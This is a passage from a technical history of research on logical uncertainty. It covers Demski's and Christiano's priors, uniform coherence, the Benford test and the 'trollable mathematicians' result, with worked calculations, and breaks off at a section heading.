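Since a program can compute the best assignment for each finite S to any accuracy, the limiting assignment is computable in the limit. Demski's prior has the same property, but its approximations depend on random draws and an open-ended search for contradictions. Here each stage is a calculation that finishes. The limiting assignment is still coherent, so the 2013 results apply to it too. If the reasoner starts from PA, some true Π1 sentences never reach probability 1.

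### A test on a known frequency

Christiano had objected that Demski's prior leaves the probabilities of short sentences near 1/2 even after the reasoner learns that 90% of a long list are true. Hahn's note doesn't apply this test to the entropy formula, but a calculation with two sentences is enough to show the problem.

Suppose two unrelated sentences must have an average probability of 0.9, and the shorter one has twice the weight of the other. Let p be the probability of the shorter sentence and q that of the longer one, so that p + q = 1.8. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one sentence to the other gains nothing. The entropy of a sentence with probability p changes at a rate of −log(p/(1 − p)), so the condition is

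2 log(p/(1 − p)) = log(q/(1 − q)).

The odds on the longer sentence are therefore the square of the odds on the shorter one. The solution is p ≈ 0.84 and q ≈ 0.96, with odds of about 5 to 1 and 26 to 1. The shorter sentence's probability stays closer to 1/2 because its entropy has twice the weight in the formula.

In general, a sentence's log-odds are inversely proportional to its weight. Suppose nearly all the sentences in a long list have the same length and so get 0.9, while a few are longer or shorter.

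| Length compared with most of the list | 1 bit longer | same | 1 bit shorter | 2 bits shorter | 10 bits shorter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odds | 81 to 1 | 9 to 1 | 3 to 1 | 1.7 to 1 | 1.002 to 1 |
| Probability | 0.988 | 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.5005 |

The 90% rate has almost no effect on the probability of a sentence only ten bits shorter than the rest. The entropy formula has no order of draws, unlike Demski's process, but μ produces nearly the same result. With ten sentences, each one bit longer than the one before, and an expected total of nine true sentences, the shortest gets probability 0.59, compared with 0.5 under Demski's process.

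Dropping the weights would give every sentence in the list 0.9, but would also remove what makes the limit stable. Hahn's note contains both ideas needed for a better remedy, but lists them separately. If the reasoner learns the μ-weighted frequency, so that it expects the true sentences to have 90% of the total weight, the weights cancel from both sides of the condition for the maximum, and every sentence gets exactly 0.9, whatever its length. Demski's process improved only partly when given the same evidence. The earlier obstacles to obtaining and expressing such evidence remain.

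A small S causes the same problem here as with uniform draws. If S contains only 1,000 of the 10^100 sentences, their probabilities stay at 1/2, with or without weights. A reasoner with a realistic memory would need some further principle for treating the sentences in S as typical of those outside it.

### Storing probabilities for pairs

Besides maximizing this formula, Christiano's finished algorithm has a method for updating, described in the workshop notes *a tractable interpretable formulation of approximate conditioning for pairwise specified probability distributions*. The reasoner stores the probability of each sentence and of each pair, P(φi and φj), in a square table. For 300 sentences, this takes about 45,000 numbers.

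Any table that comes from a real joint distribution must be positive semidefinite. This means that if we assign any number to each sentence and add up the numbers of the true ones, the average square of the total, as computed from the table, is never negative. This test would have caught the mistake about a, b and c if the table included ⊤. If each of these three sentences has probability t and no two are both true, the variance of the number of true sentences is 3t − 9t², which is negative when t is above 1/3.

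Some impossible tables still pass because they are positive semidefinite. Suppose a, b and c each have probability 1/2, and each pair has probability 1/8 of both being true. The variance of the number of true sentences is then 0, so that number would always have to equal its average of 1.5, which is impossible because it must be a whole number.

To update on φ1, the reasoner needs P(φi and φj and φ1), which the table doesn't contain. Christiano instead treats the table as the covariances of a multivariate normal distribution, a bell curve in several dimensions, and finds the closest distribution in which φ1 is certain. He measures closeness by relative entropy, which has a simple formula for normal distributions. But according to the workshop notes, this method can violate the definition of conditional probability, P(φi given φ1) = P(φi and φ1)/P(φ1).

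As a repair, the notes propose centring the normal distribution on the sentences' probabilities instead of on 0, and using P(φi and φj) − P(φi)P(φj) as the covariances. This restores the correct ratio for a single update, but a second update can fail badly. Suppose three sentences each have probability 1/3, and any two of them are both true with a small probability ε. After the reasoner learns that two of them are true, the rule gives the third a probability of (−1 + 15ε)/(1 + 9ε), which is −0.78 for ε = 0.01. This happens because the normal distribution puts most of its probability on the three truth values adding up to about 1, so once two of them are 1, the mean of the third is about −1.

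A comment on the notes suggests forcing the results to stay between 0 and 1, but then the answer depends on the order in which the reasoner learns things. The more principled choice is the joint distribution over truth values with the most entropy among those that fit the table. Conditioning this distribution is simple in principle, but nobody knows an efficient general way to compute its normalizing constant, which is a sum over all the truth assignments.

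It is unclear from the abstract and the workshop notes whether the finished algorithm avoids the bias towards 1/2 for short sentences. Length weights don't appear in the notes, which is encouraging. But if E is the 90% statement, the repaired rule sets P(φi given E) to P(φi and E)/P(E), and both of those numbers are already in the table. The update therefore gives 0.9 only if their ratio was already 0.9. If the reasoner chose the table's probabilities by maximizing the weighted entropy, they could still have the bias.

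### The questions of Soares and Fallenstein

Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein surveyed the subject in *Questions of Reasoning Under Logical Uncertainty*, which MIRI released in January 2015. They argue that no satisfactory theory exists yet, despite the work of Gaifman, Hutter, Demski, Christiano and others. They are motivated by AI systems that modify themselves, which must judge how a program will behave before running it.

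Soares and Fallenstein illustrate the problem with a box that takes in a ball and drops it from one of two chutes. Someone may have the full plans of the machine inside and still be unable to work out which chute the ball will drop from. One of the two outcomes is logically impossible, but she doesn't know which. Soares and Fallenstein therefore ask what such "impossible possibilities" are, and what prior a reasoner should have over them.

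Demski's exact prior excludes impossible possibilities, but a defender can reply that its approximations allow them, such as 2^67 − 1 being prime, which Mersenne falsely believed. Limiting the sentences to a finite set S also allows them, in a more orderly way, because an impossible outcome stays open as long as refuting it requires sentences outside S.

Assigning probabilities to these possibilities is harder. *Logical Induction* notes that many proposals, including Ian Hacking's from 1967 and Christiano's, require P(A) ≤ P(B) only once the reasoner has proved that A implies B. That leaves open what she should believe before then. Suppose she has proved that A1 implies B1, A2 implies B2, and so on for a thousand pairs, but has not proved that A1001 implies B1001. A mathematician would suspect a pattern, but maximizing entropy gives "A1001 and not B1001" a probability of 1/4, as if she had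 never seen the other thousand proofs.

Soares and Fallenstein also discuss properties that a good prior should have. One reader objected that a prior can have such properties even if its computable approximations don't, so one should judge the whole algorithm by its behaviour in the limit. Soares agreed with judging the algorithm this way, but he regarded the properties as a test of whether an idea deserves further work, and expected researchers to develop the prior and its approximation together. *Top-Down and Bottom-Up Logical Probabilities* adds that some desirable properties require an uncomputable prior, and that an elegant global definition makes proofs easier.

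This is a fair defence of studying exact priors, but it doesn't help Demski's prior with the specialization problem. If the exact prior gives a short sentence probability 0.5 where the evidence supports 0.9, a better approximation only brings the reasoner closer to 0.5.

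## 2014 and 2015: Sampling programs instead of sentences

In 2014, Fallenstein, Demski and Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician at UCLA and MIRI, changed Demski's process to draw programs instead of sentences. Each program prints a possibly infinite list of sentences, and the process accepts the whole list or none of it. The result is the modified Demski prior.

### A theory with infinitely many axioms

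For example, a process that draws single sentences might miss PA's principle of induction, which consists of a separate axiom for each formula. No finite, consistent set of sentences in the language of arithmetic implies all of these axioms.

Suppose the 2012 process starts with an empty theory and uses only the symbols of arithmetic. After any number of draws, the theory contains finitely many sentences, so it leaves some induction axiom undecided, and a later draw may contradict that axiom. The construction therefore doesn't guarantee PA a positive probability, though this argument doesn't prove that the probability is 0, because the sentences that could still contradict an axiom may get longer and rarer. *Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty*, a later forum post, gives positive probability for PA as the main example of what the modified prior adds.

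However, the gap depends on the language. Stephen Kleene showed in 1952 that we can replace an infinite list of axioms with a finite one by adding predicate symbols, and William Craig and Robert Vaught strengthened the result in 1958. The result covers every theory that has only infinite models and whose axioms a program can list. For PA, we can add a predicate True(f, x), read as "formula number f holds of x". Finitely many sentences describe how True works for equations, "not", "and" and "for all". One more sentence states that for every formula f, if f holds of 0, and holds of x + 1 whenever it holds of x, then f holds of every number. Together with a few basic axioms of arithmetic, these sentences imply every induction axiom of PA.

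They can be joined with "and" into a single long sentence. Demski's 2012 language has infinitely many predicate symbols, so his process can draw that sentence. If its weight is 2^(−5,000), the process includes all of PA with at least that probability. The original prior therefore had no such gap in the language Demski used.

The more important difference concerns any program w that prints only theorems. The 2012 process might draw "w prints a false sentence" before it draws "every sentence that w prints is true", and it would then have to reject the latter. The false claim about w can be consistent because the supposed false sentence might come at a step that no numeral names. In the new version, an earlier draw can exclude w only by contradicting sentences that w actually prints. Those sentences are theorems, so a consistent theory never contradicts them. The exact priors both give every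 theorem probability 1, so this difference matters only for the approximations.

### Drawing whole lists

The construction has four steps.

1. Start with an empty theory, or with any axioms one wants to assume.
2. Feed random coin flips to a universal computer and read its output as a finite or infinite list of sentences.
3. If the whole list is consistent with the theory, add every sentence on it. Otherwise discard the whole list.
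4. Return to step 2 with fresh coin flips, and continue without end.

P(A) is again the probability that A ends up in the theory. A program that prints a thousand true sentences and then "0 = 1" adds none of them to the theory. If some 400-bit program prints the axioms of PA, it is sampled first with probability 2^(−400), so PA as a whole has at least that probability.

*Uniform Coherence* (Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2016), later retitled *Inductive Coherence*, gives a similar bound for single sentences. Any sentence that doesn't contradict the starting axioms has a probability of at least 2^(−k), where k is the length of the shortest program that prints it and nothing else. For example, "S(1) and S(2) and ... and S(1,000,000)" has millions of symbols, so its length weight is below 2^(−1,000,000). But a program of a few hundred bits can print it, which guarantees it a far higher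 probability.

The prior is coherent for the same reason as the original. For every sentence A, some program prints only A and another prints only "not A". The process therefore settles every sentence with probability 1, and the finished theory is complete and consistent.

A halting oracle is still enough for step 3, even though that step checks an infinite list of sentences instead of a single one. Any contradiction involves only finitely many sentences, so a search that runs alongside the program will eventually find it. The prior is therefore still computable in the limit.

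### The approximation and its search bound

In the 2015 version of the approximation, stage t runs 2^t randomly chosen programs for 2^t steps each. It then goes through their lists in order, spending 2↑↑t steps on each to look for a contradiction with the theory so far, and adds the list if it finds none. The estimate for A at stage t is the probability that A is added to the theory, which a program can calculate by working through the possible coin flips.

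The expression 2↑↑t stands for a tower of t twos, so 2↑↑3 is 2^(2^2), or 16.

| Stage t | Programs (and steps for each) | Steps in each search for a contradiction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 8 | 16 |
| 4 | 16 | 65,536 |
| 5 | 32 | 2^65,536, a number with 19,729 digits |

At stage 5 the process involves only 32 programs, but no physical computer could finish even one search. At stage 6 the number of steps is 2 raised to the power of a 19,729-digit number.

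The bound is this large so that the search finds every contradiction that follows from the meanings of "and", "or" and "not" alone. At stage t the lists contain at most 4^t symbols in total, so there are at most 2^(4^t) ways to assign truth values to their parts. At stage 5 that is at most 2^1,024 assignments, far fewer than the 2^65,536 steps allowed.

The version by Garrabrant and colleagues searches much less, considering only proofs up to length 2^n at stage n. It also rejects a set of sentences if it can refute some part of the set both after adding a sentence and after adding that sentence's negation. But a reviewer in *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), compiled by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, points out that even this version takes double-exponential time. At stage 10, a bound of 2^(2^n) steps is a 309-digit number.

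### Uniform coherence

The approximation is far too slow to use, but it can make good guesses about sentences before finding proofs of them. Convergence to coherence doesn't guarantee this, because guesses can converge even if the guess for each sentence is poor until the program finds a proof. Garrabrant addressed this by checking the guess for a different sentence at each stage, so that the program can't rely on proving each one first.

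Let M_n(A) be the guess for A at stage n. A sequence of sentences A_1, A_2, A_3, ... is quickly computable if some program prints the sentences in order and reaches A_n within a number of steps polynomial in n, such as n³. The sentences may still be very hard to prove or disprove. For example, "The 10^n-th digit of π is a 7" takes about n symbols to write, but known ways of computing the digit take at least about 10^n steps.

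The guesses are uniformly coherent if they meet three conditions.

1. The guess M_n(0 = 1) goes to 0 as n grows.
2. If a quickly computable sequence is such that each A_n provably implies A_(n+1), then M_n(A_n) converges.
3. If three quickly computable sequences are such that exactly one of A_n, B_n and C_n is provably true for every n, then M_n(A_n) + M_n(B_n) + M_n(C_n) goes to 1.

An earlier definition in *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* does not require the sequence to be quickly computable. It compares each guess with the sentence the sequence's program printed most recently, so there is more time to recognise a pattern that takes longer to write out.

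Condition 3 implies that M_n(A_n) goes to 1 if every A_n is a theorem. To see this, let both B_n and C_n be "0 = 1". Exactly one of the three sentences is then true, and the guesses for "0 = 1" go to 0, so the guess for A_n must go to 1. This holds even if the shortest proof of A_n grows too fast for the search to keep up. Condition 3 also implies that the gap between the guesses for two quickly computable sequences of provably equivalent sentences goes to 0. Applying condition 3 repeatedly extends it to any fixed number of alternatives, so the sum of the guesses for the ten possible values of the 10^n-th digit of π goes to 1.

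These results also cover the case of a thousand proved implications, where Christiano's entropy formula failed. If every A_n provably implies B_n, the sentences "not both A_n and not B_n" form a quickly computable sequence of theorems. The guess for "A_n and not B_n" therefore goes to 0 instead of staying at 1/4.

Uniform coherence implies ordinary coherence in the limit. A sequence that repeats one sentence A forever is quickly computable, and A implies itself, so condition 2 makes the guesses for A converge. The other rules follow from condition 3 in the same way.

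### The proof for the modified prior

*Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* credits the proof that the modified prior is uniformly coherent mainly to Fallenstein. The proof follows one sequence of random draws through later and later stages. The first hundred programs, for example, stay the same while the time for running and checking them grows.

For any quickly computable sequence of theorems A1, A2, and so on, M_n(A_n) goes to 1, even if the process never finds a proof of A_n. Let w be a program that prints the sequence. Every draw has a positive chance of picking w, so w almost certainly appears among the first N programs if N is large enough. Theorems never introduce a contradiction, so the search can reject w only if the lists accepted before it already contradict one another or the axioms. There are finitely many combinations of earlier programs. Once the search is long enough, it exposes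 every inconsistent combination before the process reaches w, and the process accepts w from then on. By stage n, w has run for 2^n steps, which eventually exceeds any polynomial, so A_n is on its list when n is large enough.

For any quickly computable sequence, one program reads a number n from its random input and prints only A_n, and another reads n and prints only "not A_n". Writing n takes about 2 log2 n bits. If the rest of each program takes 20 bits, each draw produces a given one of them with probability about 2^(−20)/n². Stage n makes 2^n draws, so the expected number of times each program appears is about 1 at stage 30 and about 430,000 at stage 50. For large n, both therefore almost certainly appear. The process can't accept both sentences, because they directly contradict each other, and it can't reject both, because the search would then have rejected the theory itself. So the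 probability that it accepts exactly one of A_n and "not A_n" goes to 1 as n grows.

**Condition 3.** The sentences "exactly one of A_n, B_n and C_n is true" are theorems, so they get in. For each of A_n, B_n and C_n, either the sentence or its negation gets in. Since the search finds every contradiction that can be derived using only the rules for "and", "or" and "not", exactly one of the three gets in, and the sum of their probabilities approaches 1. Condition 1 follows because "not 0 = 1" is a theorem.

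**Condition 2.** Let A_n be "there are fewer than n pairs of twin primes", which implies A_(n+1). In a finished theory, either every A_n is false or there is a first true one and all later ones are true. For each k, one program prints "not A_n" for n below k and A_n from k onwards, and another prints "not A_n" for every n. Exactly one of these lists fits the finished theory. Nothing accepted earlier contradicts that list, so the process eventually accepts it. The chance that A_n has been accepted by stage n therefore goes to 1 in runs where the true sentences start at some k, and to 0 in runs where every A_n is false. The overall guess is a weighted average of these chances, so it converges too.

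Open Philanthropy's reviewers doubted how much the result achieves. One asked why anyone should care about sequences in which each sentence implies the next, and suspected that no program can compute how close M_n(A) is to its limit. This is correct, because such a program would make a coherent assignment over PA computable, which is impossible. Another reviewer noted that a uniformly coherent method can assign probability 1 to a sentence it hasn't proved, as long as more computation would correct this. The theorem guarantees that the guesses will eventually be good, but not by what stage.

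### Comparison with Solomonoff's prior

Demski also compared the modified prior P with M, Solomonoff's prior for bit sequences. He added a predicate B to the language of PA, where B(n) means that the nth bit is 1. The probability of the string 101 is then the probability of "B(1) and not B(2) and B(3)".

P multiplicatively dominates M on finite strings. One program simulates the universal computer on the rest of its random input and prints B(n) or "not B(n)" for each bit of the simulated output. PA's axioms do not constrain B, so these lists are always consistent with PA. If the simulating program is 200 bits long, it comes first with probability 2^(−200), so P(x) ≥ 2^(−200) M(x) for every string x. For the 2012 prior, Demski had only conjectured a weaker, exponential relation to a prior over programs.

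He then argued that the dominance is strict, meaning that M does not dominate P in return. If the sentences of arithmetic are numbered, a program can print, for every sentence A, "A holds exactly when B(the number of A) does". This infinite list is consistent with PA, so it has positive probability under P. It forces the bits to encode a complete, consistent extension of PA. No program can print such a sequence, and Demski cites a result by Antonín Kučera that even a program that uses random coin flips has probability 0 of printing one. M therefore gives the set of these sequences probability 0, while P gives it a positive probability.

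Each of these sequences has probability 0 on its own, so Demski defined dominance over all events, including sets of infinite sequences. He thought this was stricter than the standard definition, which compares only finite strings, and doubted that strict dominance would hold under the standard one. In the comments, a reader proved that the two definitions agree for probability distributions, but then added the correction that M is only a semimeasure, because some programs stop printing. M(x0) + M(x1) can therefore be less than M(x), and M's values on strings don't determine its values on all other events. Demski's first theorem applies to all events only after one chooses how to extend M to them.

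No constant α above 0 makes M(x) at least αP(x) for every finite string x. Suppose one did. For each length s, take the strings of length s in which s steps of checking find no violation of PA or of completeness. P gives these strings a total probability of at least q, the positive probability it gives to complete, consistent extensions of PA, so M would give them at least αq. A randomly chosen program would then pass the test at every length, and so print a complete, consistent extension of PA, with probability at least αq. Kučera's result rules this out. P's advantage over M concerns sequences that no program can produce.

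### Programs that stay silent

The modified prior seems to do worse at a more ordinary task: predicting sentences φ(1), φ(2), ... whose truth values look like the results of a coin that comes up "true" 90% of the time. Demski conjectured that natural approximations of the modified prior, starting from the axioms of PA, fail at this task even when the reasoner has enough time to settle all the earlier sentences before guessing the next one. The process discards a program for one wrong sentence, but a program that prints nothing about the difficult sentences can't be discarded for getting them wrong.

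For example, suppose the search has settled the first 1,000 sentences, and 900 of them are true. A program that uses its random input to guess each sentence "true" with probability 0.9 matches all 1,000 answers with a probability of only about 2^(−469). Another program might print only φ(1001). It needs about 20 extra bits to specify the number 1,001, but none of the settled answers contradicts it. If the rest of their code has a similar length, such programs come up about 2^449 times as often as biased guessers that match all 1,000 answers. A program that prints only "not φ(1001)" is almost as short, so φ(1001) gets a probability near 0.5.

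This calculation supports the conjecture without proving it, since other programs might print something that links the sentences. Demski called the conjecture informal. He also thought the prior might succeed if the reasoner conditioned on each result as PA proved it, instead of assuming PA's axioms at the start.

Christiano pointed out that machine learning researchers call this kind of problem "sleeping experts". Each expert may give a probability or abstain, and the aim is to predict nearly as well as any expert on the questions that expert answers. A standard solution leaves an expert's weight unchanged when it abstains, so abstaining gains nothing. When the expert answers, the method multiplies its weight by the probability it gave to the correct answer and divides by the probability the group gave. An expert that gives the right frequency can therefore survive individual errors. If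 the group's prediction stays at 0.5, an expert that predicts 0.9 has its weight multiplied by 1.8 after each true sentence and by 0.2 after each false one, so nine true sentences and one false one raise its weight about fortyfold.

### The Benford test

Garrabrant and others had been working on the same task separately. In *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and The Benford Test*, Garrabrant, Bhaskar and colleagues (2015) proposed a test based on Benford's law. Under this law, which many collections of numbers follow, the leading digit is d with frequency log10(1 + 1/d), so about 30.1% of the numbers begin with 1. The powers of 3 provably follow this law.

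The test uses the numbers 3↑^n 3, where each additional arrow repeats the previous operation. One arrow gives 3^3, or 27, and two give 3^27, or 7,625,597,484,987. Three give a tower of that many threes, and nobody is likely ever to learn its first digit. All these numbers are powers of 3, so the sensible probability for "the first digit of 3↑^n 3 is a 1" is log10(2). A program passes if its answers for these sentences converge to that value under a time limit far too short for computing the digits.

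Treating equally long sentences alike is enough to get the right probabilities for the digits of π, but not for the first digit of 3↑^n 3. If the search is too short to settle that digit, and the nine possible answers have programs of equal length, the modified prior gives each answer a probability of about 1/9, or 0.111. For the digit 1, this is well below the correct value of 0.301. Uniform coherence doesn't prevent this error, because nine probabilities of 1/9 add up to 1.

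A program could pass by having 0.30103 written into it, so the paper also defines a general version. Let S be a set of sentences, all of which the set theory ZFC can prove or refute, and suppose a program can recognise its members within a time limit T. S is an irreducible pattern with probability p if no program W that works within the limit can pick out members with a noticeably different frequency. Precisely, if r is the fraction of true sentences among the first m members that W selects, then

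|r − p| < c · K(W) · √(log log m) / √m,

where K(W) is the length of W in bits and c is a constant for the whole pattern. With c = 1, a 10-bit program and natural logarithms, the permitted difference is about 0.016 after a million sentences and 0.0017 after 100 million. The flips of a real biased coin almost surely satisfy such a bound for some c. To pass the generalized test, a program's answers must converge to p on every irreducible pattern. Nobody has proved that the sentences about 3↑^n 3 form one, or even that the first digits of these numbers follow Benford's law.

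### The algorithm that passes

Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and the Benford Test*, describe their algorithm as a search for the right reference class. It considers two kinds of program. One, called X, picks out a class that includes the sentence. The other, Y, picks out a class that also includes the sentence but may have a different frequency of true members. For a candidate probability P, the algorithm looks at the sentences in both classes that it has already settled. If there are Q of them and a fraction F are true, the pair gets a score equal to the larger of

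K(X) and |F − P| · √Q / (K(Y) · √(log log Q)).

For each P and Y, the algorithm finds the X with the lowest score. For each P, it then takes the highest of these scores over all Y, and it answers with the P whose highest score is lowest. A good P is therefore one that a simple reference class supports and no simple subclass strongly contradicts.

Suppose a predicate φ holds for 90% of all numbers but only 20% of those that end in 3, and n ends in 3. Suppose also that the program for the class of all φ(n) takes 10 bits and the one for numbers ending in 3 takes 15. After the algorithm has settled 10,000 sentences about numbers ending in 3, their evidence against P = 0.9 scores only about 3. That is less than the 10 bits for the broad class, so 0.9 still does better than 0.2. After a million such sentences, the evidence against 0.9 scores about 29, while 0.2 has a score of 15 from the length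 of the narrow class's program, so 0.2 now does better. Many values near 0.2 have the same score, but more evidence narrows the range.

The proof that the algorithm passes the test uses the program Z that recognises the pattern S. If X is Z, the score of the right probability p never exceeds a fixed bound, whatever Y is, by the definition of an irreducible pattern. If Y is Z, the score of any other fixed value eventually exceeds that bound, because programs X longer than the bound score too high, and for each of the finitely many shorter ones, the evidence against the wrong value grows without limit. The answers therefore converge to p.

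The algorithm needs about T(N) · N⁴ · log T(N) steps for sentence number N, and Garrabrant and colleagues don't consider it practical. They say its main drawback is that it isn't designed to satisfy the probability axioms in the limit. The 2015 preprint proves that its answers go to 1 along the sequence A, "not not A", "not not not not A" and so on if A is provable, and to 0 if A is refutable. Garrabrant and colleagues could not say whether the answers converge if A is undecidable. They also left open whether any program could both pass the generalized test and converge to coherent probabilities.

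### Two goals and no common method

The question was still open in April 2016, when MIRI's *New papers dividing logical uncertainty into two subproblems* (2016) announced the coherence paper and a newer treatment of frequencies by Garrabrant, Soares and Jessica Taylor. The newer paper deals with answers that arrive after ever longer delays, as when a program predicts ever longer computations. If the answer to question n takes 2^n steps to arrive, only about 20 answers have arrived after a million steps, and standard methods can't reliably identify the best predictor. The proposed algorithm compares predictors only on widely spaced questions, so that each answer arrives before the next comparison. One of Open Philanthropy's reviewers found errors in the main proof but thought the authors could repair them with considerable effort.

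According to MIRI, the methods for logical relations and for frequencies didn't appear to help with each other's problem and looked hard to reconcile. The modified prior's guesses respect provable relations because it accepts or rejects whole lists, but it therefore also rejects a program that gets the frequency right and a single case wrong. The Benford algorithm tolerates single errors because it only compares frequencies, but it doesn't link a sentence's probability to those of its consequences. No known method met both goals until *Logical Induction* appeared in September 2016.

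## 2015 and 2016: True proofs shown in a bad order

A reasoner who uses the modified Demski prior changes her mind in two ways. She conditions on evidence, and when her search finds a contradiction, she throws out the list of sentences that caused it and goes on drawing. Only conditioning is a Bayesian update. Demski and Garrabrant found the same split in every prior they came up with, and called it the two-update problem.

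The discussion of Hahn's note centered on the difference between adding an axiom and conditioning on it. Here a newly found proof has the same effect as a new axiom. If the process settles a and then b by fair coin flips, and the search proves that they can't both be true, rejecting b whenever a is in the theory gives them probabilities of 1/2 and 1/4, respectively. Conditioning on the proved result would give each a probability of 1/3.

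*The Two-Update Problem, Part 1* considers a quick fix for finite sets of axioms, which is to define the prior over those axioms as the axiom-free prior conditioned on them. Adding an axiom then gives the same result as conditioning on it, by definition. But the approximations must still incorporate proofs as the search finds them, and they still do so by discarding and redrawing.

### Reasons to want a single update

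In his 2014 report, Christiano gave a reason to doubt that it's fine for proofs and evidence to work differently. He called it the paradox of ignorance. Two reasoners want to know whether "for all x, φ(x)" is true. They use the same prior and the same axioms, but one has far more computing power. Both have a machine that calculates whether φ(x) holds for any given x, but takes longer as x grows. The sentence is true, but PA can't prove it.

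Suppose the weaker reasoner gives the universal sentence probability 1/10, and thinks that if it is false, each case is independently true with probability 1/2. After the machine quickly confirms ten cases, her probability for the universal sentence rises to about 99%. The stronger reasoner has already proved the first million cases and given each probability 1, so she learns nothing from the machine until it confirms case 1,000,001. Her own proofs might already have raised her probability for the universal sentence just as much, but the way these priors update on proofs doesn't guarantee this, so extra computing power could leave her worse off.

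A second reason is Demski's conjecture, in *Strict Dominance for the Modified Demski Prior*, that the modified prior could learn frequencies if the reasoner conditioned on each result as PA proved it. If a program doesn't settle φ(1001), later draws have to, and conditioning keeps only the runs in which they settled it correctly. If PA's axioms are in the theory from the start, later draws can't get the sentence wrong, so a program loses no probability by leaving it unsettled.

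Demski's main reason was that a reasoner should approve in advance of how she will respond to a proof. *Naturalistic Logical Updates* illustrates this with a puzzle from Vladimir Slepnev. A nearly infallible predictor commits to a rule before it computes the millionth binary digit of π. If the digit is 0, it will ask you for $100. If the digit is 1, it will pay you $10,000, but only if you would have handed over the $100 had the digit been 0. It then computes the digit, tells you that it is 0, and asks for the $100.

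Someone who doesn't know the digit, and gives each value probability 1/2, values a policy of paying at 1/2 × $10,000 − 1/2 × $100, or $4,950. Someone who has already computed the digit sees only a loss of $100 and refuses. So the first person would prefer not to become like the second. Demski concluded that a reasoner should keep a single prior that leaves much of mathematics uncertain, judge her plans by it, and treat proofs as evidence within it. When no such predictor is involved, the plan she thinks best for the case where a proof appears should still seem best to her after it appears. Conditioning the prior on proofs seemed the natural way to ensure this.

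### Starting from a prior that knows no logic

The simplest attempt gives every sentence probability 1/2, independently of the others, and conditions on each logical relation as the prover finds it. If the prover shows that φ implies ψ, where ψ has not come up before, this rules out the case in which φ is true and ψ is false, so the odds on φ halve from 1:1 to 1:2. There are infinitely many such proofs, because φ implies "φ or χ" for every sentence χ. Ten of them bring the odds down to 1:1,024. Each proof that "φ and χ" implies φ doubles the odds instead. If PA never settles φ, the probability of φ depends on which kind of trivial proof the prover happens to list.

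Solomonoff's prior looks like a better starting point, but it gives the set of all consistent and complete answers probability 0, so conditioning on consistency would mean dividing by 0. Fallenstein suggested giving the programs a halting oracle. Consistent answers then have positive probability, but no program can approximate the result. *The Two-Update Problem, Part 3* credits another idea to Garrabrant or Fallenstein. A "backup machine" prints an answer for every sentence and can revise each answer a limited number of times. Demski expected this to make conditioning on logic possible, but nobody had worked out whether a program could approximate the conditioned prior.

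### Updating on "φ is provable"

In Demski's own solution, the reasoner also has beliefs about what is provable. The sentence □φ means "φ is provable in PA". When she finds a proof of φ, she conditions on □φ instead of φ, and her prior is built so that she is then certain of φ as well.

The prior uses a logic called GLS, which contains the rules for "and", "or" and "not", some rules for □, and the principle that whatever is provable is true. PA cannot prove that principle about itself, so the reasoner trusts PA more than PA's own proofs can justify. GLS is otherwise very weak. It treats quantified sentences as unanalysed units, so it can't prove that "for all x, x = x" and "for all y, y = y" are equivalent. The advantage of this weakness is that a program can always decide whether a set of sentences is consistent under GLS.

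The construction is otherwise the same as in 2012, with GLS as the test for contradictions. Because each check ends, a program can compute the probability of A to any desired accuracy. It works through the possible sequences of draws until A or "not A" has come up in all but a tiny share of them.

Demski called the resulting updates "naturalistic" because the source of a proof doesn't matter. If a reliable machine across the room reports a proof of φ, the reasoner becomes confident of □φ and so of φ, just as if she had found the proof herself. This removes the paradox of ignorance, which came from treating an outside prover differently from an inside one. The post left open whether the reasoner's probabilities converge as she learns more theorems.

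### Halving the odds with a true statement

They need not, as Demski showed in *All Mathematicians are Trollable* (2016). A "troll" here is someone who shows a reasoner only true proofs, in an order chosen to mislead her. The simplest version of the result, due mainly to Garrabrant, is about a reasoner who conditions on theorems directly. It makes three assumptions about her prior P:

1. A program can compute P to any accuracy.
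2. P is propositionally coherent, meaning that it obeys the probability rules wherever "and", "or" and "not" alone are enough to apply them.
3. P gives no theorem of PA probability 0.

Let φ be any sentence with a probability strictly between 0 and 1. The first step is to find a theorem ψ whose probability given φ is at most 1/2.

Suppose every theorem had a probability of at least 0.7 given φ. Every refutable sentence would then have at most 0.3, because its negation is a theorem, and inseparability rules this out for a computable assignment. So some theorem t has a probability below 0.7 given φ. If that probability is 0, t will do as ψ. If not, the same argument applies to P given both φ and t, and yields a theorem u with a probability below 0.7 given φ and t. The sentence "t and u" is a theorem too, and its probability given φ is below 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.49. (Demski's post applies inseparability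 at 1/2 directly. The second theorem is there because a program can't always tell whether a number it is approximating is exactly 1/2 or slightly more.)

The troll now shows the reasoner a proof of "φ implies ψ", which is a theorem because ψ is one. Suppose φ has probability 0.80 and ψ has probability exactly 1/2 given φ.

| Case | Before | After conditioning on "φ implies ψ" |
|---|---|---|
| φ true, ψ true | 0.40 | 0.67 |
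| φ true, ψ false | 0.40 | 0 |
| φ false | 0.20 | 0.33 |

The statement contradicts only the middle case. It removes at least half of the probability on φ and none of the probability on "not φ", so the odds on φ fall by at least half. The new assignment still meets all three conditions, so the troll can find another theorem and repeat the step. The same theorem would not work again because the reasoner is now certain of ψ given φ.

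| True statements shown | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odds on φ (at most) | 4 to 1 | 2 to 1 | 1 to 1 | 1 to 2 | 1 to 4 | 1 to 8 |
| Probability of φ (at most) | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.11 |

After 20 statements the odds are at most 1 to 262,144.

Each update is reasonable from the reasoner's point of view. Demski compares it with learning of the Banach–Tarski paradox, a theorem that one can cut a ball into finitely many pieces and reassemble them into two balls of the same size as the original. The proof uses the axiom of choice, and someone who finds the conclusion absurd may come to doubt the axiom. Here, the reasoner doubts ψ only because she hasn't seen its proof. If she saw that proof too, "φ implies ψ" would no longer affect her probability for φ, which would be the same as if she had learned ψ alone. The troll withholds the proof of ψ, or moves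 on to another theorem she doubts.

### Up again, and back and forth

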